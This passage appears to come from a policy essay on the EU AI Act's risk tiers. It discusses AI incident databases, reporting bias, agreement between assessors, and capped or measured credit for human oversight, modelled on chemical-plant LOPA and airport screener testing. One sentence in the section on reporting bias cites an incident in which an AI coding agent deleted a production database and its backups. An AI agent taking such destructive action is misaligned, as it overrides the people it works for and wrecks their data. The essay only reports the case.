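MIT AI Risk Repository's *Incident Overview* uses a language model to label reports in the public AI Incident Database. It puts 5% of incidents in the Act's prohibited tier and 26% in its high-risk tier, so more than two thirds fall outside the two strictest tiers. An earlier version, MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, gave 3% and 35%. The change could come from new incidents or changes to the classifier, and the project says its patterns are only indicative.

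The reported incidents are weak evidence that the Act's list misses most of the danger. About half involve systems that generate video, voices or images, and many of those incidents are scams. The Act deals with synthetic media mainly through labelling duties, and fraud is already a crime. Scammers would also ignore the duties the Act places on high-risk providers.

The incident percentages also don't show whether systems on the Act's high-risk list cause incidents more often than others, because that depends on how many high-risk systems exist. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) classified more than 100 company systems under drafts of the Act. It found 18% high-risk and 42% low-risk, with the rest unclear, so the high-risk share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. If 18% of all systems are high-risk and they cause 26% of incidents,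 each causes on average about 1.6 times as many incidents as other systems do. If 58% are high-risk, each causes about a quarter as many. The samples are too different for either figure to be a real estimate.

The second project, *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), is much bigger. It grouped 264,776 news reports into 54,386 incidents and used a language model to assign a tier to each. On a test set checked by experts, the model identified the right tier only 54% of the time, though it correctly identified whether the harm came before or after deployment 94% of the time. If it did equally badly on tiers in the full set, about 25,000 incidents have the wrong one. Zhang and colleagues recommend using the labels for aggregate analysis rather than to judge individual cases, but this many errors could distort the totals too.

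Even the number of incidents is uncertain. When Zhang and colleagues tested their grouping method on 351 known incidents, it split them into 476. An earlier, looser method had merged more than 260,000 reports into a single incident.

### Reporting bias

Reporting bias arises when some harms are more likely than others to reach a database. Suppose a deepfake tool and a hiring tool each harm 1,000 people. Victims or journalists report one in ten deepfakes, because anyone can see them, but only one in a thousand unfair rejections, because applicants rarely learn why they were rejected. The database then contains 100 deepfake incidents and one hiring incident, although the two tools harmed the same number of people. Even in New York City, applicants who look for an audit of a hiring tool rarely find one.

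The rules for what counts as an incident add to the problem. RiskNet includes a report in its incident count only if the report has an identifiable main actor, type of incident and AI system, and a time or place. A database deletion easily meets these criteria, but a ranking tool that slightly lowers the scores of thousands of older applicants over several years may never produce a single event to report. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) describes a similar problem at the AI Incident Database, where a backlog of reports did not qualify as incidents under the entry rules but still showed where AI could do harm. The paper proposes a looser category for them.

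Language and publicity also affect the records. About two thirds of the reports that RiskNet grouped into incidents came from one commercial collection of Chinese news. Around 30% of its incidents had a single report, while one had 151. Early reports can also be out of date within days. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists significant data loss. The entry's machine-written summary is dated 27 April, a day after Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data.

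For comparing lists with residual risk, the most serious gap in the databases is that they record few cases where oversight worked. When a caseworker notices a false fraud flag and deletes it, nobody writes a news story. The databases therefore consist largely of errors that people failed to stop, and grouping systems by how often they appear there can't show what share of errors people catch.

### Whether assessors agree on the tier

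The fourth test is easier to study because researchers can give several people the same system and compare their answers. The available studies come close to this but mostly measure something else.

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, had 78 employees of a large industrial company use a web tool to classify AI systems under the Act. The researchers watched 11 and let the other 67 work alone. Of those who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and 9 mentioned the question about whether EU product law requires an outside check. Answering it can require knowing the details of 20 laws. Several of the 11 observed employees also answered questions about banned practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system instead of considering its intended use, which often led to the wrong tier.

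Participants were more confident when a system had a clear purpose, and often struggled when it had many functions or was still in development. Chatbots and coding agents have both problems more often than a CV-ranking tool does, so they may be harder to classify. But participants brought their own systems, so Schnitzer and colleagues measured how difficult classification was, not whether two people would classify the same system the same way. They also collected their data before the European Commission published its guidelines, and those guidelines may have made some questions easier.

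*From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) does measure agreement, but on a different task. Four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into categories, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.69. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, so 0.69 is substantial but far from perfect. Agreement was lowest, at 0.61, for the category that needed the most judgement about AI. The experts who checked RiskNet's labels reached a kappa of 0.74 across all labels, not just tiers. A language model had suggested those labels, which probably made the experts agree more.

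Intended purpose is fairly easy to apply when somebody has written it down. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), a language model read short specifications that included a system's domain and intended use. It scored 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones on F1, a measure that falls when the model misses systems or labels too many. It had trouble separating the two lower tiers, which matters less because few duties depend on that boundary. RiskNet's model had to infer the tier from news stories about incidents, which may explain part of its much lower accuracy.

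Two assessors estimating residual harm would have more to disagree about, because each would need a figure for the catch rate. They could agree closely if both used the same test of the same reviewers, but their answer would then apply only to that workplace.

To find out which approach predicts harm better, researchers would have to choose a sample of systems before anyone knew which ones would do harm, classify each by use and by tested residual risk, and record the harm over several years. RiskNet and the MIT project cannot show which is better because they start from incidents and so leave out the systems that caused none. Schnitzer and colleagues cannot show it either, because they start from systems but do not follow them into use.

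## Ways to combine a list of uses with tested oversight

Legislators don't have to choose between a list and residual risk. They could combine the two in at least three ways, and a single law could use all of them:

- In a list-first scheme, a system's use or capability determines whether someone has to examine it, and the residual risk they find determines its duties.
- In a capped-credit scheme, human oversight can lower a system's assessed risk, but only up to a fixed limit, however good the provider says the reviewers are.
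- In a measured-credit scheme, oversight counts only at the catch rate that reviewers achieve in use, and the credit ends if monitoring shows a decline.

### Examining listed systems before setting their duties

The EU's Code of Practice and the frontier developers' frameworks already come close to a list-first scheme, but they use capability thresholds instead of a list of uses. The AI Act's rules for listed uses only partly fit such a scheme, because having good reviewers doesn't reduce a provider's duties.

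Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes a similar order for AI in general. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose developers define an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car is designed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in a city or in snow. Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. The developer would also have to describe what people do in the process, because a vague reference to a "human in the loop" hides risks. The scenario method of Novelli and colleagues could serve as the assessment.

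Suppose two benefits offices use the same fraud tool, and it wrongly flags 1,000 families a year at each. Officials catch 80% of the false flags at the first office and 20% at the second, so 200 families face a wrongful investigation at the first and 800 at the second. Both offices would have to explain their decisions, hear appeals and keep testing their officials, even if the test results were good. The regulator could then order an outside audit every year at the first office and every three months at the second.

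This design misses any use that its list leaves out, so nobody would examine a therapy chatbot that isn't listed. But an examination costs a provider less than meeting the full set of high-risk duties, so legislators could make the list longer.

### How chemical plants limit credit for people

Chemical companies have dealt with exaggerated oversight for decades. Many use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified check of whether a process has enough safeguards. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body, developed it with Dow and other companies in the 1990s. It became the recommended method for British fuel depots after an overfilled petrol tank led to a huge explosion at Buncefield in December 2005.

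The analyst estimates how often something will go wrong, multiplies that by the probability that each layer of protection fails, and compares the result with a target. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) gives the example of a depot that fills its tanks 50 times a year. If staff open the valves to the wrong tank once in 200 fills, they make this mistake once every four years on average. If an operator then fails to respond properly to the high-level alarm one time in ten, a tank overfills once in 40 years. To meet a target of once in 10,000 years, the depot would need other layers that reduce the risk by a further factor of 250.

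A tenfold reduction is usually the most that a company can claim for a person's response to an alarm. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, set conditions even for that:

- The response must be independent of whatever went wrong. An operator who caused the problem can't also count as the protection against it.
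- The operator must have time to notice the problem, decide what to do and do it. The paper usually looks for more than 10 minutes for work out in the plant, or 5 minutes in a control room.
- The company must show that the response works, preferably through drills, and somebody must audit the evidence.

Some evidence supports the cap. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) estimates that operators fail to respond correctly about 5% of the time under the best conditions, which analysts normally round up to 10%. Fatigue alone can multiply error rates by as much as 20.

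HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, also treats one failure in ten as typical. It accepts that a company may achieve one in a hundred if it takes exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them. The cap is therefore a default that companies can exceed by accepting stricter rules. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* puts alarms that are claimed to reduce risk more than tenfold in a separate class, where the operator counts as part of a formal safety system.

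*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) reports that companies still use optimistic figures for human reliability and make claims that cover detecting a hazard but not acting on it. HSE would refuse credit for an operator who relied on the same sensor as the control system or had other demands on their time. Many AI reviewers would fail on similar grounds. The people who checked the targets before the Minab strike relied on the same outdated record as the software, and Poland's employment advisers were overworked.

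Training material from Purdue University also says that engineers shouldn't count the operator as a safeguard more than once. By the same logic, if two recruiters read the same AI summary and each is assumed to reduce risk tenfold, their employer shouldn't claim a hundredfold reduction.

### Claimed, capped and measured credit

A catch rate converts into a risk reduction as follows:

**risk reduction = 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate)**

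Suppose a hiring tool would cause 1,000 points of harm without review. Its provider says that recruiters catch 99% of its errors, but in a test they catch 60%.

| Basis for credit | Catch rate | Risk reduction | Harm that the scheme assumes is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's claim | 99% | 100 times | 10 |
| Cap | 90% | 10 times | 100 |
| Measurement | 60% | 2.5 times | 400 |

A regulator who accepts the claim underestimates the remaining harm by a factor of 40, while one who applies the cap underestimates it by a factor of four. The cap is useful when nobody has tested the reviewers, but here it still overstates how much they reduce harm. A sensible rule would use the measured reduction or the cap, whichever is lower.

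Tenfold is probably too generous for people reviewing AI recommendations. In the experiments on human review, they caught between about 20% and 70% of errors, which reduces errors by a factor of 1.25 to 3.3. Their job is also harder than the plant operator's in one respect, because no alarm alerts them to a bad recommendation, which usually looks much like a good one. A twofold cap, equivalent to a 50% catch rate, would be a safer default for untested reviewers, though even that would overstate how well some of them perform. Canada's scheme is stricter still, deducting at most 15% of the risk score.

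### Airports that test their screeners every day

Srivastava proposes measured credit for AI oversight, which would need a kind of monitoring that airports already run. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of 1% to 4% of real bags. The software records whether the screener spots each one. If they do, it identifies the threat as fictional, and they check the bag again without the added picture.

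*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. The airport doesn't move to a different risk tier, but a regulator could apply the same principle to a company that gets credit for the people who review its AI. If the reviewers' catch rate fell below the level that justified the credit, the company would lose the credit until the reviewers passed a new test.

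*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, provides the best evidence that such scores reflect real performance. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The scores predicted how well screeners did in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. These screeners were looking for weapons and had no automated explosive detection, so the study doesn't show that planted errors would work equally well for people who check AI.

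Scoring individuals fairly takes a lot of data. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation between scores reflected real differences between screeners. When a score has consequences for the person, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. By the formula that fitted their data, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 images and reaching 0.9 about 390. At this airport, where 2.9% of images contained a planted threat, a screener would have to check roughly 13,400 bags to see 390 planted images. A regulator deciding on a company's tier needs only the team's catch rate, so it could pool all the reviewers' results.

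Monitoring can also stop without anyone noticing. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that nearly 14% of US airports submitted no planted-image results in the 2013 fiscal year. Some had switched the tests off because the software didn't work with new X-ray machines, and the screening agency had no process for checking whether every airport had reported. In a measured-credit scheme, missing data should end the credit just as a bad score would.

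### Testing AI reviewers with planted errors

A regulator could test the officials who check a benefits-fraud tool in five steps:

1. Collect errors that the tool has made, and create realistic copies with fictional claimants.
2. Mix them into the officials' ordinary work at about the rate at which real errors occur.
3. Count an error as caught only if an official corrects it before the decision would take effect.
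4. Include correct outputs, to find out how often officials wrongly overrule the tool.
5. Calculate the lowest catch rate that is reasonably consistent with the result, and base the credit on that.

The last step matters because a team can score well on a small test by luck. If the true catch rate is *p*, the chance of catching all of *n* independent errors is *p*ⁿ. After a perfect score, the 95% lower bound on the catch rate is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%. For 30 planted errors, the bound is 90.5%, which barely justifies the full tenfold credit.

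| Errors caught | Observed catch rate | 95% lower bound | Risk reduction credited, with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 90% | 10 times |
| 29 of 30 | 97% | 85% | 6.7 times |
| 18 of 30 | 60% | 43% | 1.8 times |
| 180 of 300 | 60% | 55% | 2.2 times |

Small tests can also fail good reviewers. A team that catches 95% of errors on average has only a 21% chance of catching all 30 planted errors. With 300 planted errors, the regulator could allow 20 misses and still be confident that the catch rate was above 90%. The same team would pass that test more than nine times out of ten.

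People can easily read too much into a perfect record. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills at three companies' chemical plants in which no operator failed. If the drills were comparable, the pooled results show a success rate of at least 97%. But some alarms had only five drills each, and five successes out of five show only that the rate is above 55%. The drills also skipped the first part of the job, because the tester handed the operator a card describing the alarm. Bridges and colleagues recommend doubling the observed error rate to allow for the stress of a real event, but this makes no difference when the observed rate is zero. It would be better to double the 3% upper bound on the error rate, giving 6%.

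### Tests that reviewers recognise

If officials can tell which cases are fake, the test will overstate how many real errors they catch. Airport screening has the same problem. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images, and 34% looked physically wrong or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was only 8% for threats projected onto a bag instead of loose items in a tray, so better design could remove much of the problem. Copies of an AI tool's real mistakes should be harder to recognise than errors an inspector invents, especially if the regulator replaces them regularly.

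Planting too many errors also distorts the result, because people miss more errors when errors are rare, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* notes for baggage screening. A test in which half the cases are wrong is therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers catch errors in an office where the tool errs once in 50 cases. Even a modest number of planted errors may keep reviewers more alert than usual. That helps, but only while the tests continue, so credit for oversight should end when the tests do.

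### The cost to small firms

Testing can take little of operators' time. Bridges and Clark describe a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses. Drilling each operator on each response once a year, at 10 minutes per drill, would take 2,600 drills and about 430 hours, or roughly 1% of the operators' time. Bridges and colleagues think testing 5% to 10% of the combinations of operator and response may be enough if the responses are similar.

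The harder problem for a small firm is having too few cases. An office that handles 1,500 cases can plant 30 errors at a rate of 2%, but an employer with 100 applicants a year would need 15 years to plant that many at the same rate, and its staff and software would have changed long before then.

A software provider could pool tests across its small customers, although one careless employer might go unnoticed if the average is good. Regulators could also share the cost of writing test cases. The UK already does this for aviation, where the Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library* lists fictional threat images approved for use on screening equipment.

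Testing could also be voluntary for small firms. A firm that didn't test its reviewers would keep the full duties. Large companies would still have an advantage, because they could spread the cost of earning lighter duties over many more decisions. A regulator could reduce that advantage by giving small firms free test cases, but it shouldn't assume that their reviewers are good without testing them.

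### Rare disasters and violations of rights

Tests with planted errors can't show that people will stop a disaster that has never happened. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than one in 10,000 dangerous outputs, a regulator would need about 30,000 tests with no misses. Even then, the tests would cover only failures that somebody had thought of. Khlaaf argues that developers can't quantify the novel failures of AI systems as engineers do for industrial control systems. LOPA has a similar limit, since Bridges and colleagues don't allow credit for a response that requires the operator to diagnose a new kind of fault.

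A combined scheme should therefore not count human oversight as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm, and should rely instead on capability thresholds and fixed safeguards. Drills are still worth running because they can reveal a stop button that doesn't work, but passing them shouldn't lower a system's risk tier.

Violations of rights raise a different objection, because an employer can't defend discrimination by pointing to an average. If a hiring tool unlawfully rejects 100 people and recruiters reverse 60 of those rejections, the other 40 people have still suffered discrimination. An apology can't give someone back a job that went to another applicant, or undo a night in a police cell. Srivastava and Sah expect automation to increase losses more steeply where errors are irreversible, which is a reason to set a lower cap for arrests than for product recommendations.

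A company that gets credit for its oversight could reasonably face fewer inspections or have less to report. That credit shouldn't lift a ban or remove anyone's right to an explanation or an appeal. The regulator would also need separate results for each group that the tool might treat unfairly. If recruiters caught 80% of the errors against men and 40% of those against women, the average could be 60%, and a regulator who saw only that average would miss the discrimination.
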